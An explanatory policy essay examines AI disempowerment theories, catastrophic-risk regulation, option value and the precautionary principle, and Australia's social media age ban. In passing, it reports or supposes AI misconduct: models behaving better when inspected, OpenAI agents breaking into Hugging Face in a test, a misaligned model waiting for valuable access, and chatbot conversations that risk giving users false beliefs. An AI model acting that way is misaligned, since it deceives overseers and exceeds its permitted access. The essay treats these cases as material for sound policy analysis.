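3. Governments pay less attention to citizens. The evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly off oil or similar income. Many are undemocratic, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tracked countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. The effect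 on living standards is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi citizens, who have free health care but little say in government. Their position is closer to relative disempowerment.

4. Citizens lose their other means of pressure. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. AI could replace both, and better surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow. Governments already use AI for surveillance, but none has replaced its army and police with machines, so this link is largely conjecture.

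5. The loss becomes permanent. Even the worst past regimes depended on people, which limited how long they could neglect basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit, and that people would then have no way back. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) offers a formal model of one such trap. Reliance on AI erodes people's ability to adapt, and once that ability falls below a minimum it keeps falling. The model shows that the trap is possible in theory, but there are no data to show that it exists. This is the most speculative link.

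*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on a related question, whether people hand over their judgment to AI. The study searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones in which Claude could give users false beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written.

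In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or different people were leaving ratings. Users also approved of the moderate and severe cases more often than average, so a company that trains its models to win approval could make the problem worse.

Most of these cases show potential rather than confirmed harm, and having a chatbot write one's love letters is very different from losing political power. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a possible link between the two. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the human members had stopped using their own judgment. More and more important work would then reflect values that nobody on the team held. The study did not measure whether this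 is happening.

### What regulators could catch

California's and New York's laws on catastrophic risk count only harm from a single incident. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the attack on the power grids might qualify, but the damage that made recovery so hard would have come earlier. Lost wages could also lead to lost influence without any incident. If 10,000 companies each replace a few hundred workers, each company's decision may be lawful and account for about 0.01% of the total.

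Lawsuits would face the same problem. A New Mexico judge held Meta responsible for contributing to a harm that other platforms had also caused, but Meta's contribution was large. A court could hardly order one of 10,000 employers to pay for the decline of democracy. It might award damages to someone a chatbot had manipulated, but that would not reduce unemployment or surveillance.

Platform-style monitoring could catch more. Regulators can count scams and privacy breaches and order companies to reduce them. But checks on individual items can miss a dangerous pattern, as Facebook's did in Myanmar. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and reasonable, yet together the answers could make it harder for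 the user to consider other explanations.

Li and colleagues therefore want developers to test long series of conversations, and users to be able to report a pattern without identifying one offending sentence. They accept that it is hard to establish what caused a slow change. In a four-week trial they discuss, people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomly assigned the amount of use, so unhappy people may have used it more. Li and colleagues also warn that looking for patterns requires sensitive chat histories. Careless monitoring could add to the surveillance in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

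Someone would also have to combine the findings from different companies and industries. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators that each watch one sector and share what they learn, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' and AI's shares of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how vulnerable a society is and how well it could cope with shocks from AI. These measures could show a decline years before any incident.

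But regulators would need to know what level is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question to later research. They would also need the power to respond. An AI regulator can fine a developer for a poor risk assessment, but it usually cannot set taxes or unemployment benefits. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

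Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems can own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that avoid them would gain an advantage. Redistributing the tax revenue would replace some of people's lost income, but it would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

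### Can anyone test the argument?

Gradual disempowerment is hard to refute because it could look like prosperity for a long time. Both rising and falling wages are consistent with the theory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the danger as serious but says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines that danger, even for military AI alone.

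Estimating the probability of the whole chain is harder still. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chain has a 33% chance of being completed. At 50% each, the chance is 3%. Simulations do not solve this problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that neglect slow problems because visible crises take up their attention. In that simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about institutions that nobody has observed.

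Kasirzadeh considers the complexity of the accumulative view an advantage because it makes the view more realistic than a story about one runaway machine and encourages detailed monitoring. Researchers can test some of the theory's links separately, although its realism does not make it testable as a whole. For example, they could study whether governments become less responsive to voters when they rely less on taxing wages. Clear evidence that they do not would weaken the theory considerably.

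### Who would lose power?

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control, and sees no convincing reason to expect AIs to collude against them. He expects many competing AIs, with plenty of human owners, to keep one another in check. His point about collusion partly misses the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who assume no collusion and argue that competition itself pushes people aside. His question about control is harder to dismiss. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* similarly argues that the theory depends on how well institutions serve people today, which Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged.

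*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, makes a stronger objection. If AI does all the work, the income still goes to the AI's owners, who are people. The likely result would then be extreme inequality, with a small group in control. The notes estimate that this outcome, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AI. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme version of the theory, but extreme inequality would still be bad for people who own nothing.

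Governments could tax the owners and share out the money. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit replies that people tend to rely on the state to fix the economy, on culture to fix the state, and on the economy or the state to fix culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three would be losing their need for people at the same time.

### Would societies adapt?

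In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both theories for describing societies that slide towards disaster with little opposition. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. In some places, such as the European Union, job protections and welfare systems may also soften the shock.

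Jedlička goes too far in claiming that the theories include only effects that make the danger worse, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. The broader criticism is fair, but resistance does not guarantee safety. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, which might weaken a society further. Kulveit and colleagues say that a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that does not.

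Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can travel fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is also evidence of resilience.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can wait to address a slow danger, because they will understand it better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help. Waiting would be sensible if people kept the power to act, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose that power as the problem became clear. Taxes on AI companies, for instance, would be easier to pass before those companies dominated the economy and paid for most election campaigns.

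### Does the idea distract from sudden catastrophes?

If manipulation, job losses and privacy breaches all count as existential risks, the term may lose its meaning, and money could move away from preventing engineered pandemics or loss of control. Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced AI as well as wider monitoring of slow harms, but she does not claim that every social harm threatens civilisation. Li and colleagues likewise say slow harms deserve serious attention, without claiming they are as severe as existential ones. Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control does not come first.

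Regulators can act against a scam without calling it existential. The label matters when they have to choose between priorities, and they could reserve it for harms whose removal would make a collapse less likely. By that standard, a biased hiring tool would be unjust but usually not existential. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on one AI model, that dependence would be more likely to qualify. Giving them independent backups would reduce it and also limit the damage from a sudden attack.

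## When irreversibility justifies acting before the evidence is in

Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis who would rather wait are betting that people will still be able to act once they know more. Lawmakers must decide whether to make the same bet about sudden catastrophes. In September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment how California should govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. It warned that without proper safeguards powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms" (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025).

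They accept that experts disagree about how likely these harms are, but they argue for acting anyway because of a dilemma described in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for stronger evidence, it may be unprepared or no longer able to do anything about the danger, for instance because AI capabilities have jumped suddenly.

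Bommasani and colleagues also argue that evidence can include more than past harm. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. For AI, they cite companies' test results. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need. In April OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats.

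### The dispute over internet history

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as one of their main historical arguments for early action. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. A 1976 article had already documented 339 computer crimes and explained why the operating systems of the time were hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and within a day had infected between 5% and 10% of them. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained as the network became commercial. Bommasani and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and cite an estimate that consumers now lose between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP a year.

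Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, reviewed the March 2025 draft for the Internet Governance Project and called this part "really bad history". In 1975 the Internet Protocol and smartphones did not exist, and the Bell telephone monopoly was still in place. Regulators could not have secured a global public network that nobody was planning to build. Mueller thinks that if they had tried, they would have guessed wrong about most of the problems and helped the telephone companies block a competitor. He concludes that people discover what a transformative technology does by using it, and so have to "respond to problems as they arise".

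Mueller is right about the 1970s. The final version of the California report still claims that researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades earlier", but the article it cites came out only 12 years before Morris's 1988 program and attributed the weaknesses to operating systems rather than the internet. The years just after 1988 look more like a missed opportunity, because everyone had seen what a self-copying program could do and the commercial internet was still small. But acting then would have been a prompt response to an existing problem rather than to a prediction, which is what Mueller recommends.

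The report's comparison with tobacco is more convincing. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and cigarette companies confirmed the harm in their own studies while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The first American rule, a one-line warning on packets, came in 1966, and many people died because of the delay. But the evidence existed and the companies hid it, so the case supports compulsory disclosure more than it supports acting without evidence.

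### Are the harms ordinary?

Mueller also objects that the harms in the draft are the ones people have argued about for years: fraud, abusive images, malware, bias and lost jobs. He thinks none of them is really catastrophic, and he saw no evidence that frontier models had transformed any of them. He would regulate particular uses of AI, such as flight control, rather than general models.

That describes much of the list fairly. But the final version also includes biological and chemical attacks, which Mueller's summary of the draft leaves out. It also includes loss of control, which he treats as an ordinary malfunction, like a bridge collapsing. Unlike a faulty bridge, an AI system might behave better when an inspector is watching. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no product for an industry regulator to inspect. A terrorist could also use a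 downloaded model without needing an approved product.

The two sides disagree less about timing than it seems. Mueller accepts that people can anticipate problems up to three or four years ahead. Anthropic needed to look only three months ahead to prepare safeguards for its next model, and a rule about models due in the next year or two would be well within Mueller's limit. The two sides still disagree about whether to act within that time, before anyone has been hurt. For most internet harms, waiting was tolerable because companies could repair their software and most victims could recover. The case for acting sooner depends on how much it matters when companies can't repair the software or victims can't recover.

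### The Rio Declaration and option value

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment. Under the declaration, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage (quoted in Sunstein, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003).

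This modest rule removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not require anyone to act, and it covers only measures that are worth their cost. It also leaves open how much more a government should spend to prevent a harm because it is irreversible.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let a company cut it down. If the officials preserve it, they can still allow logging later, once they know more about what the forest is worth, but if they allow logging now, they lose that choice for good. Arrow and Fisher argued that the officials should count the lost choice as a cost of logging. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

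Arrow and Fisher derived option value for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result, so it does not depend on a dislike of risk. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Fisher later wrote that option value applies when people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, can expect to learn more with time, and have at least one choice that is irreversible.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI model would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. It has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case deploying it would also cause an irreversible loss of 300. Deploying it now brings benefits of 20 and an expected loss of 15 (5% of 300), so the expected net benefit is 5.

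The developer could instead wait for one period while researchers find out whether the model is dangerous. If it is safe, the developer deploys it for the remaining period and gains 10. If it is dangerous, the developer never deploys it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 95% of 10, or 9.5. Waiting is the better choice even though it gives up half of the possible benefits.

Small changes to the example can reverse the answer:

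| Assumptions | Deploy now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 300, and waiting reveals the truth | 5 | 9.5 | Wait |
| Loss of 300, and waiting teaches nothing | 5 | 0 | Deploy now |
| Loss of 150, and waiting reveals the truth | 12.5 | 9.5 | Deploy now |
| People can stop the harm after one period, at a loss of 20 | 18.5 | 9.5 | Deploy now |

If waiting teaches nothing, the developer later faces the same 5% risk with only one period of benefits left. Deploying then would be worth 10 minus 15, so the developer would do better never to deploy, and waiting is worth 0. If waiting does reveal whether the loss will occur, it is the better choice only when the loss exceeds 210. With a loss of 150, for example, the expected loss is 7.5, which is too little to justify giving up a period of benefits.

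In the last row, the developer deploys the model and watches what happens. If it is dangerous, people get the first period's benefit of 10, suffer a loss of 20 and switch the model off. Deploying now is worth 95% of 20 plus 5% of minus 10, or 18.5.

Irreversibility alone does not justify waiting, since a permanent loss of 150 was too small. The loss must be large, there must be something to learn by waiting, and the delay must prevent more loss than it causes. If the loss were above 400, refusing to deploy would be better than deploying now even with nothing to learn, but that would be an argument for a ban rather than for keeping a choice open.

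The last row describes many platform harms reasonably well, and Mueller's advice to launch the product, watch it and fix what goes wrong is sound for those harms. But the advice assumes that somebody will stop the harm. In a 1989 case about a federal project on undeveloped land, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, warned that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have built. They may never use their option to stop. Facebook could have changed its systems in Myanmar before 2017, and OpenAI could have stopped its tests before the break-in.

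### How much would a delay teach?

In the example, researchers learn for certain whether the model is dangerous. Suppose instead that their test clears every safe model but misses some dangerous ones. With a loss of 300, waiting is better than deploying now only if the test catches at least 69% of dangerous models. No AI developer has shown that its tests are that good at finding hidden misalignment, and METR had doubts about Anthropic's tests.

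In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months so that a rival does not take the lead. Without protection, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all of the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.

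Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months in all. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the researchers would need about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

A delay can be well worth it if research is productive enough. One of Gan's plans does safety research first, then the same development that would have happened without the delay. At the lowest research productivity that lets the plan keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

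These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The model is more useful for comparing kinds of delay than for its exact figures. If a company stops developing new AI models and uses all its computers to serve customers, its existing AI models remain as dangerous as before and its researchers learn little. A law that only imposed a waiting period could have the same result.

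### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should accept some loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The loss can be money, a delay or an inconvenience. A developer accepts this kind of loss when it offers a model through its own servers before releasing the weights. Some users cannot modify the model or run it privately for a while, but the developer can still withdraw it.

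The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people today should not pay for the climate problems of future generations, who will probably be richer. Sunstein adds that future generations will probably also know more, which strengthens the case for delaying expensive precautions. For open-weight models, however, expecting to know more later is a reason to delay release, because release is the irreversible step.

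Sunstein's other rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special measures against the worst outcomes for two reasons. First, people underestimate the expected harm from extreme losses. A 1% chance of 100 million deaths amounts to a million deaths on average, but is easy to dismiss as unlikely. Second, sometimes nobody can put a probability on the worst outcome, so regulators cannot calculate an average.

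The principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm can support different measures. The catastrophic harm principle can justify safeguards against a cyberattack that would do huge but repairable damage, even if regulators have nothing more to learn. But it gives no reason to stop the release of a harmless open-weight model. Both principles apply to an open-weight model that might help someone make a pathogen.

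As Sunstein noted, every loss is irreversible in some sense, even that of a wisdom tooth. An option-value calculation can account for this because it counts permanent losses from waiting as well as from going ahead. In the example, waiting permanently gives up a benefit of 10 but is still the better choice because it avoids a larger expected loss. The calculation requires an estimate of what it would cost to restore the earlier state, not a sharp line between reversible and irreversible harm.

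*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) identifies a second meaning of the word, the loss of something unique. An extinct species or a dead child has no substitute, and a figure such as 300 does not show that. No amount of money paid afterwards would put the loss right. Sunstein does not infer that such things are infinitely valuable, since people constantly accept small risks to them.

### The costs of precaution

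Some versions of the precautionary principle are much stronger than Rio's. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists called for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even when cause and effect had not been established. They did not require the threat to be serious or irreversible.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. He gives the example of a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would kill more than 100 people a year. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year, and some researchers estimate that regulation leads to one extra death for every $7 million it costs, because poorer people are less healthy. On that estimate, the new limit could kill nearly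 30 people a year. Someone who refused to accept any possible risk could neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one. Long trials of new medicines raise the same problem, since they protect people from dangerous drugs but keep good ones from patients who need them.

Delaying AI could cause deaths in the same way. Suppose new AI models would help doctors save 100,000 people a year, and a precaution delays them by a year. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, so the precaution would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimates of that chance are 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The delay would therefore have to remove about a sixth of the risk if progress is slow, but only an eightieth if it is rapid.

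Precaution can also entrench power. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, they gain a protected market, and officials gain control over a technology that everyone uses. Neither group will want to give that up. Mueller thinks early control of the internet would have protected the telephone companies and helped authoritarian governments keep out information they disliked.

Regulators can reduce this danger by giving a restriction an expiry date and choosing the measure that concentrates the least power. Governments have also reversed some restrictions. The US government once controlled exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed those controls, but by then people had lost several years of better security.

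Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle is paralyzing does not apply to the California report. He regards weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's, as unobjectionable, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended only more disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, without proposing to delay any model. California later adopted much of this in SB 53. Even Mueller welcomed their support for independent research. Measures this undemanding would be worth having even if every possible harm were reversible, so the report's warning about irreversible harm could have supported stronger ones.

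### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can account for most of the expected loss. The best-known version of this problem is in the economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It arises when a risk has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls too slowly to offset the loss's growing size.

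Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100, and each tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it five times less likely. The loss of 100 adds 1 to the expected total, a loss of 1,000 adds 2, a loss of 10,000 adds 4, and the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase made the loss 20 times less likely, the amounts would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total would never exceed 2. The two cases differ only in how likely the most extreme events are, and there is almost no data on those.

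Weitzman showed that under such uncertainty, a standard analysis of climate change can recommend almost unlimited spending to avoid the worst outcomes. He listed runaway computer systems among other dangers that might be similar. Another climate economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions. Analysts can avoid an infinite answer by capping the loss, for instance at the value of every human life, but then their answer depends heavily on the cap.

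The same arithmetic can justify the opposite policy, because there is also a tiny probability that a delay would leave the world without the AI it needs to stop a deadly pandemic. If any imaginable disaster counts, the possible losses are enormous on both sides and the calculation does not help anyone choose. It is more sensible to count only dangers with a plausible mechanism and some supporting evidence. AI-assisted biological attacks meet that standard, and most expert estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are well above the minute probabilities that make this problem troubling.

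Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that those estimates mean much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe lack both the record of similar events that car insurers have and the precise model that poker players have. The forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

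*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain risks. It discusses an alternative from climate and disaster planning, Robust Decision Making, which hardly anyone has tried on frontier AI. Planners using this method test each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one best guess.

In the earlier example, suppose the chance that the model is dangerous could be anything from 0.5% to 10%. Deploying now is worth 18.5 at the low end and minus 10 at the high end, while waiting to learn the truth is worth between 9 and 10 throughout. The developer misses a gain of about 8.5 if it waits when the risk is low, but ends up 19 worse off if it deploys when the risk is high. A regulator who wants to avoid the larger mistake will make it wait. If the range stopped at 5%, deploying would be at most 4.5 worse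 than waiting, while waiting could still miss a gain of about 8.5, so the same regulator would let it deploy. People using this method have to agree on which probabilities are plausible, but they don't need one exact probability.

### When learning requires deployment

People may learn little by waiting if they can discover a model's dangers only by using it. Mueller believes this is true of every transformative technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, similarly finds that a company that waits stays flexible but does not learn how the technology would work in its own business. The study's alternative is a pilot, which costs something but lets the company learn before it commits.

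A pilot can work for society too. Suppose that in the earlier example we would learn nothing by waiting, but a trial with a tenth of the users would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The trial brings a tenth of one period's benefit, worth 1, and a tenth of the danger, an expected loss of 1.5. Deploying the model later if it is safe adds 9.5. The total is 9, compared with 5 for deploying to everyone at once and 0 for waiting.

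In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use a formal model to reach a similar conclusion: society should adopt a new technology gradually if it learns about the risks over time. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

For an open-weight model, a trial has to come before release, as when Z.ai gave security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Even a longer trial would miss some dangers, and a successful one is better evidence about accidents than about deliberate attacks. Trusted partners will find ordinary faults but may not try what a determined terrorist would, and a misaligned model might behave well until it had access to something worth taking.

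### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think regulators are bad at identifying AI's risks before deployment, so precautions will often address the wrong risks. Better defences would help wherever an attack came from. Their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), suggests screening orders for synthetic biological material, tracking access to dangerous substances, and helping hospitals, schools and power companies find their security flaws.

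Defences of this kind can remove the need for a delay. If they cut the loss in the example from 300 to 150, deploying now becomes the better choice. They would also be useful if AI turned out less dangerous than people fear. In a related argument it calls *Radical Optionality*, the AI law research group LawAI says that AI could transform society within ten years in ways nobody can yet foresee, so governments should keep their options open and build the institutions they would need to oversee AI.

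But resilience takes time to build, and some losses leave no survivors to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access gains a few months at most and should not be the main defence, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor would allow precaution, but only with a stronger justification, because it restricts companies that have not harmed anyone. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a broad licensing system. But a company that releases a dangerous model also relies on a controversial belief, that the risk is acceptable, and it imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it.

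Their account of uncertainty gives an unexpected reason to wait, because waiting is worth more if research can settle whether a danger is real. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. But the astronomers could keep measuring without making a collision more likely, whereas AI companies keep building more capable models while the research goes on.

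Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend promoting open models, cautiously, because this spreads power and gives defenders better tools. They acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. A government that changed course could restrict new releases, but it could not recall the models people had already downloaded. Better evidence beforehand would be more useful for this measure than for any other they propose.

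## Australia's minimum age for social media: precaution applied to platforms

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. It did so as a precaution, while researchers were still arguing about how much social media harms children. The rule covers all children under 16, including many who would have come to no harm, and it applies without anyone having to complain or sue first.

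### What the law requires

Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it, and gave platforms a year to prepare. It applies to ten services, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026): Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Reddit, Kick and Twitch. Most of them already had a minimum age of 13, largely because of a US law on children's privacy, but they usually accepted whatever date of birth a child typed in.

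The law restricts accounts rather than viewing, so a child can still watch a YouTube video without logging in. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from opening or keeping accounts, but the Act does not list those steps. A platform might estimate a user's age from a selfie or from what the user posts. It can accept government ID but can't insist on it, and it must destroy personal information collected for an age check once that information is no longer needed. Children and parents face no penalties, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*.

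The original maximum fine was A$49.5 million, or about US$34.5 million. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government had raised it to A$109.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026). The Associated Press still gave the old figure in November, perhaps because the old limit applies to earlier breaches. Even the higher figure equals just over three hours of Meta's 2025 revenue.

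The Act also requires an independent review within two years of the start date, by December 2027. Much of the evidence will probably come from the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, which is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years.

### Five million closed accounts

Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. They had removed another 310,000 by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact*. The total is about two accounts for every Australian aged 8 to 15.

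The number of children with accounts fell much less. In eSafety's long-term study, 52.4% of children aged 10 to 15 had a social media account in December and 42.1% in March, a drop of about a fifth. Australia has roughly two million children in that age group, so about 200,000 fewer had accounts after platforms closed five million. Some children had several accounts, and others opened new ones. eSafety warned that removal counts are "not determinative" of whether a platform has taken reasonable steps, EducationHQ reported.

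The share of children using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). This figure overstates evasion because it includes children who lawfully watched without logging in. But most 10- to 15-year-olds were using social media as often as before, and their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). Google had warned before the law took effect that parents can supervise a child's YouTube account but not a child who watches logged out.

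An independent study in the British Medical Journal reached similar results. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months afterwards. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The law doesn't cover the oldest group, so they provide a rough comparison. If use would otherwise have risen among younger teenagers too, the law may have had a little more effect than the before-and-after figures show, though the sample is too small to conclude much.

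About two-thirds of the adolescents had come across an age check, usually a request for their age or a photo. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's. JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026) described how some platforms also let children repeat the same check until they passed. If a selfie check wrongly passes a 14-year-old one time in five, a child who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of getting through.

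There is no clear evidence that children moved from social media to AI chatbots. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that eSafety found no statistically significant change in chatbot use, although nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, which the law doesn't cover.

Both surveys stop in March 2026, and Meta has removed many more accounts since then. It said in August that it had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts. By 6 December the total had reached 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta credited AI that looks for underage users, easier reporting for parents and stronger barriers to signing up again. Some of the later removals may have been new accounts opened by children Meta had already removed, but the increase suggests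 Meta could have found many more children in the first months than it did.

### Enforcement and the High Court

In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year (eSafety, 2026). It was still investigating at the end of July. Part of the difficulty was getting evidence from inside the companies. In June the government proposed letting the commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the commissioner was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case against the five services but had not filed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

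A court may therefore have to decide what "reasonable steps" means more than a year after platforms had to start taking them. Like the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, eSafety is enforcing a preventive duty after the fact. Meta complains that platforms are removing teenagers inconsistently, and wants the phone's operating system or app store to supply one reliable signal of age. That would move age checks to Apple and Google, and might be better for privacy, since users would prove their age once instead of to each service.

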